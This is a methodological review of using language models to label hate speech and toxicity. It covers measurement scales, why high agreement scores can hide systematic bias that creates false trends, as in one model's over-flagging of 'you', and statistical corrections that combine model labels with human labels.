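An R² of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, almost the same as RoBERTa achieved in 2020 after training on the corpus. So large general-purpose models, with help from a regression, roughly matched a much smaller model trained for the task. Telling the models to answer as members of particular demographic groups made them less confident but did not bring their judgments closer to people's.

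Girón, Miralles and colleagues use a simpler version of the same idea in a system called xList-Hate. A language model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about specific features of a text. The questions are based on criteria that many definitions of hate speech share. This could help when laws or platforms define hate speech differently, because the rule for combining the answers can change while the answers stay the same.

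### More work, and only one corpus

Answering the ten questions takes much more work than answering one. Kennedy and colleagues' raters took a median of 49 minutes to judge 26 comments, or almost two minutes each, and received $7. Only 20 of those comments were new, so having four people rate a new comment cost about $1.40. Paying all 11,143 raters cost about $78,000. Researchers who want a scale for another property, such as offensiveness, would also have to define its levels, write and test the questions, and arrange the overlap between raters. Sachdeva and Boudol acknowledge this overhead but think it is worthwhile.

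Using language models as raters removes most of the cost per comment, since a model can answer all ten questions at once. People's ratings are still needed to show that the models flag too readily on one question and too rarely on another. The 70 reference comments were enough to estimate a model's overall severity, but testing its treatment of different groups took thousands of comments.

The evidence for the method also comes from a single corpus. Its comments are in English, and people in the United States rated them in August and September 2019. Slurs, coded phrases and attitudes have changed since then, and sentiment toward a group such as immigrants may relate to hatred differently in another country. Sachdeva and Boudol warn against applying their results to other languages. They also took only one answer per question from each model, so they couldn't measure how much its answers vary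 from run to run. Because the corpus is public, some models may have been trained on it, which could make them agree with the human scores more closely than they would on new comments.

### Is hatefulness one thing?

The Rasch model assumes that a rater's severity is the same for every comment. This seems slightly wrong. Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026), in *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, found that, in ratings of comments about people of color, the wording associated with high ratings differed between White raters and raters of color. This difference explained only 1.9% of the variation that remained after accounting for the wording both groups reacted to and the average difference between the groups. A single severity value per rater therefore seems to be a reasonable approximation for this corpus.

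The assumption that all ten questions measure the same property is harder to defend. The correlations between them range from 0.31 to 0.93. The highest is between violence and genocide, so the scale nearly counts one thing twice. At 0.31, two questions share only about 10% of their variation. The reliability of 94% shows that the score is precise, but a precise score can still combine different properties, as the sum of a person's height and weight would.

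The lower end of the scale, where Kennedy and colleagues place supportive speech below neutral speech, is questionable for a similar reason. This order treats support as the opposite of hatred, but a single post can praise one religion and insult another. A neutral remark about the weather is also no more hateful than a message of solidarity.

Combining the answers also hides differences that matter to moderators. For a given rater, the Rasch model gives the same score to any two comments whose numbered answers add up to the same total. Suppose one comment calmly argues that a people is inferior, so the rater says yes to inferiority and no to insult. Another swears at the same people without calling them inferior, so the rater gives the opposite answers. If the remaining answers match, the two comments get the same score. Such cases are not rare. Herrmann and colleagues found that tone and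 content diverged in about a fifth of the memes they labeled.

Researchers could test whether one dimension is enough by fitting a second model with separate scores for tone and content, then checking which model better predicts answers left out of the fitting. If the two-score model predicts them clearly better, a website could set one threshold for rudeness and another for attacks on a group.

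## What a high agreement score does not show

A researcher who wants to know whether online discussions turn nastier as they go on needs labels for far more comments than people can read. Researchers usually have people label a few hundred comments, check that a model agrees with them, and let the model label the rest. This assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the question under study, that the model and people give the same labels for the same reasons, and that the model will agree with people as well on new texts as it did in the test.

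### The case for replacing raters

Some recent evidence supports the practice. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-labeling tasks from 14 political science studies, such as spotting negative campaigning or moral rhetoric. The three researchers independently labeled 100 texts from each study and gave 13 models the same instructions. In the seven studies on which the researchers agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the researchers' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

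The models also tended to disagree with people about the texts that people disagreed about among themselves. In the first seven studies, the models matched one researcher about 89% of the time when the other two agreed, and 66% of the time when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers have little reason to trust careful people over recent models when the two disagree.

Model labels can also work well as training data. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to find hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. They paid people $316 to label 3,800 comments and paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label about 25,000. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better when tested against human labels that had been set aside, but only if GPT-5.2 had answered the same two questions as the human raters: whether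 a comment concerned immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

Hakimi and colleagues wanted a classifier that matched people, so they could test for that directly. Even so, other versions of the model labels led classifiers to flag too many comments about border control and economic competition. A researcher comparing hostility between topics would then overestimate it for those two, even if the overall agreement looked good.

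### The same kappa with and without a false trend

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which don't push the labels in any particular direction, from systematic ones, which do. Yue and Vance (2026) give an example of how much damage systematic errors can do in *"You" Is Not Toxic*. Suppose comments are divided equally among depths 0 to 6, where depth 0 is the comment that starts a thread, depth 1 is a reply to it, and so on. At every depth, 10% of comments are toxic, and a labeler catches 80% of them. The labeler also wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments at depth 0 and one percentage point more at each further level.

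| Depth | Toxic comments flagged, per 1,000 comments | Acceptable comments flagged | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | 45 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 80 | 72 | 15.2% |
| 6 | 80 | 99 | 17.9% |

This labeler has a kappa of 0.58, but its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 points per level when actual toxicity doesn't rise at all. Another labeler that wrongly flagged 8% of acceptable comments at every depth would make the same number of mistakes of each kind, so its kappa would also be 0.58, but its labels would correctly show no trend.

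Yue and Vance prove that the error in a trend always has three parts:

reported trend − raters' trend = (recall − false-positive rate − 1) × raters' trend + *F* + *T*

If a labeler's recall and false-positive rate are the same at every depth, its mistakes only shrink a trend in toxicity, as long as recall is higher than the false-positive rate. For example, if toxicity rose by 1 percentage point per level of depth, a labeler with 80% recall and an 8% false-positive rate would show a rise of 0.72 points per level.

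*F* is the effect of false positives that are more common at some depths than at others, and *T* is the same for correctly flagged toxic comments. To calculate *F*, take every acceptable comment and add up:

*w* × (*Y* − false-positive rate)

Here *Y* is 1 if the labeler flagged the comment and 0 if it didn't. The weight *w* is the comment's depth minus the average depth, divided by the sum of the squared differences from that average over all comments. Deep comments have positive weights and early ones negative weights, so extra false positives deep in a thread push the trend up. In the example, the raters' trend and *T* are both zero, and *F* is 0.9 because the false-positive rate rises by 1 point per level among the 90% of comments that are acceptable. Only *F* and *T* can create or reverse a trend, and kappa measures neither.

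### How "you" changes the result

This happens with real comments too. Yue and Vance rebuilt the reply threads of 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. Toxicity falls by 0.12 points per level of reply depth according to the raters' majority labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku 5.5's labels. *F* accounts for 90% of the difference.

False positives were more common deeper in a thread because Haiku was more likely to flag comments with second-person words ("you", "your" and so on). It flagged 12% of the acceptable comments that contained none and 51% of those with four or more. The corresponding figures for a single rater, compared with the majority of the others, were 6% and 10%. People address each other more often as a conversation goes on. A second-person word appears in 23% of acceptable comments at the start of a thread and 61% of those six or more replies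 down. Haiku therefore flags more of the deep comments, which makes the discussion seem to escalate.

When the researchers compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the false rise disappeared. But comments containing "you" may differ in other ways, for example by disagreeing with someone more often. To test the effect of the word itself, the researchers changed "you" to "they" or "them" in the 24,116 comments that contained a second-person word, out of a sample of 60,668. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". Rewriting reduced the gap between Haiku's trend and the raters' from 1.23 to 0.40 points per level, so the pronouns had caused about two-thirds of the gap. Changing "they" to "you" in clearly acceptable replies raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

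Nobody asked people to judge the edited comments, and some may really have become milder. "You're lecturing a fence post" is ruder to its reader than the same remark about someone else. Haiku might also have noticed rudeness that the raters missed. But among comments that no rater objected to, it still flagged 8% of those without a second-person word and 43% of those with four or more. Checking only the comments that divided raters would miss these flags, even though Nakamura and colleagues found that models tend to go wrong where people disagree.

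The raters had seen each comment alone, as Haiku had. Haiku's error among replies rose from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level when it was also shown the parent comment (the one being answered), although this context might have helped it recognize ordinary conversation. Other raters had judged 9,903 of the replies with the parent in view. Toxicity fell by 0.13 points per level in their labels but rose by 1.92 in Haiku's. Rewriting the pronouns in both comments now removed only a quarter of the error in exchanges that contained a "you", so Haiku was also reacting to something else in them.

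Attempts to improve the prompt also increased the error. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself increased it by 0.26 points per level, and letting Haiku reason at length increased it by 0.83. Adding eight labeled examples increased it by 0.29 but raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27, so a researcher who chose between these prompts by kappa would have made the error worse.

All seven language models in the study over-flagged "you", but this affected the trend much less for the five open models. When each model flagged as many comments as the raters did, four of the five had errors of 0.18 to 0.26 points per level, and the error for Gemma 3 27B could be due to chance. The only commercial models were Haiku and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the size of Haiku's error may not be typical of other companies' models.

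### Would higher agreement be enough?

Haiku's kappa of 0.25 was lower than a single rater's 0.43, so an ordinary agreement check would already have raised doubts. Across the classifiers and language models that Yue and Vance tested, higher kappas usually went with smaller errors in the trend. No labeler with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed a trend or produced a statistically significant one where the raters' labels showed none.

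Even a kappa of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that a labeler will correctly show whether toxicity rises or falls deeper in a thread. If 76 of 1,000 comments are toxic and a labeler with that kappa flags 76, it misses about seven toxic comments and wrongly flags about seven others. Toxicity will seem to rise if the misses are all near the start of threads and the false positives are all deep inside them, and to fall if the positions are reversed. Yue and Vance calculate that, on the news comments, such a labeler could show anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. At a kappa of 0.5, the range is from a fall of 3.02 to a rise of 7.12.

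These are worst cases, and real mistakes are unlikely to follow such a regular pattern. Very high agreement probably limits how much they distort the results. On Wikipedia talk pages, the classifier Detoxify had a kappa of 0.91, and its labels showed a rise within threads of 6.73 points per level instead of 7.27. But kappa was a poor guide for choosing between language models. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100 and the researchers flagged the highest-rated 7.5%, its kappa was 0.31, compared with 0.26 for Gemma. Yet the raters' labels on the same sample showed a fall of 0.16 points per level, and Gemma's showed a similar fall of 0.22, while Haiku's showed a rise of 0.23.

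Researchers also can't use agreement scores to correct the trend afterwards. A common correction divides the reported trend by recall minus the false-positive rate. This undoes the shrinking caused by evenly spread mistakes, but it also enlarges *F* and *T*. In the worked example, the false rise would grow from 0.9 to 1.25 points per level (0.9 / 0.72). For Haiku, it grew from 0.93 to 2.02.

As a better check, Yue and Vance suggest calculating the trend using only comments that the raters called acceptable. Flags on these comments should be about equally common at every depth. Haiku's flag rate rose by 1.02 points per level, and a single rater's rose by 0.01.

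### Agreement on new texts

The problem with "you" varied with the kind of text. Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on two sets of Reddit threads, posts from Gab, and discussions between Wikipedia editors, asking about what the raters had looked for, such as hate speech or personal attacks. Haiku flagged acceptable posts containing "you" 3 to 8 points more often than other acceptable posts, compared with 17 points on news comments. In conversations with chatbots, where most acceptable turns address the other party, "you" made no difference.

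Part of this difference comes from the question. When the researchers asked about toxicity on the same forums, the gap was 11 to 28 points. Some of those flags may be right, because a post can be toxic without being hate speech.

The effect on trends varied even more. In one of the Reddit sets, hate speech fell by 2.52 points per level by the raters' labels, but by only 1.19 by Haiku's. On Gab, the figures were 1.95 and 1.01. Haiku's labels showed a rise on news sites that the raters' labels did not, but only about half the fall that the raters' labels showed on the two forums. A check on news comments would not have predicted the error on the forums.

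### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also match people's labels for reasons that will fail on other texts. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, looked for this in ethical judgments in general, not hate speech judgments. They asked people and models for verdicts on 500 short items from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions, and for 300 of the items also had them choose their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88% to 89% of the time.

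The people and the models agreed less on their reasons than on their verdicts. In one item, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. Across the items about duties and excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the three leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

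The two reasons lead to different answers when an excuse is irrelevant but innocent. One item asks whether someone is supposed to walk the dog soon, and the excuse is that they walked it yesterday. All the people rejected this as irrelevant. Several models rejected it as morally wrong, and one accepted it.

People also differed from each other in their reasons, which makes the gap between people and models less striking. Machidon and colleagues let annotators choose several moral principles per item, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, and measured how much two sets of choices overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. For duties, the overlap was 0.27 between two people and 0.24 between a person and a model. For everyday wrongs, it was 0.42 and 0.35. There were only five annotators, all with a similar Central European background.

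The researchers warn that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict. Editing the text and seeing whether the verdict changes gives more direct evidence. When Yue and Vance changed "you" to "they" in comments that raters had called toxic, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 74% to 65%, so some of its correct answers had depended on the pronoun. Haiku would probably miss a larger share of toxic comments on a forum where people insult third parties.

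### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labeling tasks, three of them about hate speech, and 2,361 hypotheses that researchers might test with the labels. Each hypothesis compared two groups of texts. One example is that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with labels from 18 models, each given several prompts.

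When human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for the two situations, which gives 31% for GPT-4o. The smallest models had an error rate of about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels.

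Accurate labels didn't guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, a model with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong ones half the time. High agreement among the human annotators didn't guarantee correct conclusions either, nor did passing the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model does as well as one more rater.

Some of the 31% may not be due to flaws in the models. A small change in the labels can make a barely significant result insignificant, and errors were most common near the significance threshold. Using a different person's labels would sometimes change the result too. In samples of 10,000 to 100,000 news comments, Yue and Vance found that a single rater's labels led to a different conclusion about depth from the majority's in 15% to 37% of samples. Haiku's labels did so in 70% to 100%. The models that Baumann and colleagues tested are also older and could write only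 very short answers, without reasoning first, so the 31% is not a good estimate for current models. But the finding that accurate labels can lead to wrong conclusions doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Researchers can also get the result they want, deliberately or not, through their choice of prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers choose the model and prompt publicly before the analysis and report every combination they try.

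### Correcting a model with human labels

Researchers can also use human labels to correct a model's results. If raters label a random sample of the texts, researchers can measure the model's error and subtract it. In the worked example, the labeler flags 12.5% of comments at depth 0 and 17.9% at depth 6. A large enough random sample would show that these figures are 2.5 and 7.9 points too high. Subtracting the errors gives 10% at both depths, which removes the false trend.

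The general formula gives every text a corrected value:

corrected value = *g* + (*S* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is the model's label, *Y* is the human label, *π* is the chance that the text is chosen for human labeling, and *S* is 1 if it is chosen and 0 if it isn't. If raters label one comment in 20, each sampled comment also stands for 19 others, so the model's error on it counts 20 times. A comment that the model flagged (1) and a rater called acceptable (0) gets a value of 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19. This value makes no sense for a single comment, but the estimate, averaged over all possible samples, equals the result of full human labeling. This is true even if the model is bad, which only makes the estimate less precise.

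Two established methods, prediction-powered inference (PPI++ is a refined version) and design-based supervised learning (DSL), usually draw the human sample uniformly. Yue and Vance designed a third, Threadsafe, which sends raters the comments that matter most. Under its basic rule, the chance of sampling a comment is proportional to |*w*| × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *w* is the comment's weight in the trend and *p* is its estimated probability of being toxic. Comments far from the average depth and comments whose label is hard to predict are therefore more likely to go to raters. A small part of each sample is still drawn uniformly in case the predictions are wrong.

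The methods were tested on fully labeled datasets, so each estimate could be compared with the raters' actual result. A 95% interval should contain that result 95% of the time.

| Method | Intervals containing the raters' result, 250 labels | Worst case | Width of Threadsafe's interval relative to this method's, 1,000 to 8,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threadsafe | 95% | 92% | – |
| DSL | 93% | 79% | 0.75 |
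| PPI++ | 89% | 55% | 0.63 |
| Human labels only, uniform sample | 90% | 59% | 0.51 |

With 1,000 human labels, Threadsafe's typical margin of error for the depth trend was 0.54 points per level, small enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 250 labels, the margin was 1.34, which was too large to rule it out. Even with 8,000 labels, it was 0.16, so the method couldn't distinguish the raters' slight fall of 0.12 from no trend. The method's designers produced these results and used the same datasets to choose its settings.

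### Using probabilities instead of single answers

A correction works better when the model's output predicts the human label more closely. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Xinyue Wang and Qunhua Li tested whether it helps to keep the probability that a model gives each possible answer. If a model gives "hateful" a probability of 55% for one comment and 98% for another, keeping only the most likely answer labels both hateful, although people are more likely to disagree about the first.

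Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for such probabilities on three datasets. Without human labels, the probabilities gave more accurate estimates than single answers in only five of nine comparisons, but with a sample of human labels for correction, they did so in all nine. In the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, Wang and Li estimated how answers about hate speech differed between Twitter, YouTube and Reddit, using human labels for 300 of 2,974 comments. The table shows the typical error of these estimates in percentage points, with DSL as the correction.

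| Model | Single answers, uncorrected | Single answers, corrected | Probabilities, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.86 | 4.86 | 4.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.51 | 4.81 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.26 | 4.81 | 4.78 |

The 300 human labels alone gave an error of 5.23, so the models helped, but their probabilities added little. The probabilities helped more on the other two datasets, where they reduced the number of human labels needed by up to about 12%. Keeping the probabilities requires no extra human labels, so it is worth doing even for a small gain.

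Qwen's uncorrected answers had the lowest error. Correction removes a model's systematic error but adds random error from the small human sample. Here Qwen's systematic error happened to be small, which a researcher couldn't have known without human labels.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off. DSL and another correction method greatly reduced false discoveries, but they raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by as much as 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels without correction. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, at about 20%. In the other two studies, by contrast, corrected model labels gave more precise estimates than human labels alone. The difference may come from the older models and from judging results by whether they were significant instead of how close they were to the truth.

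Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range when some texts have no single correct label. If 60 of 1,000 comments are clearly hateful and another 100 could reasonably be labeled either way, the share of hateful comments is between 6% and 16%. They use disagreement between models to find likely borderline cases, then correct the resulting estimate with a random sample that people review. The basic method assumes that all the other texts are labeled correctly. Haiku's false positives on comments that no rater objected to would violate that assumption.

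Every correction also depends on how people labeled the text. Raters who saw only the replies called 7.2% of them toxic, but other raters, who could also see what each reply was responding to, called only 1.2% of the same replies toxic. A corrected estimate would match whichever figure the researchers chose as their standard.
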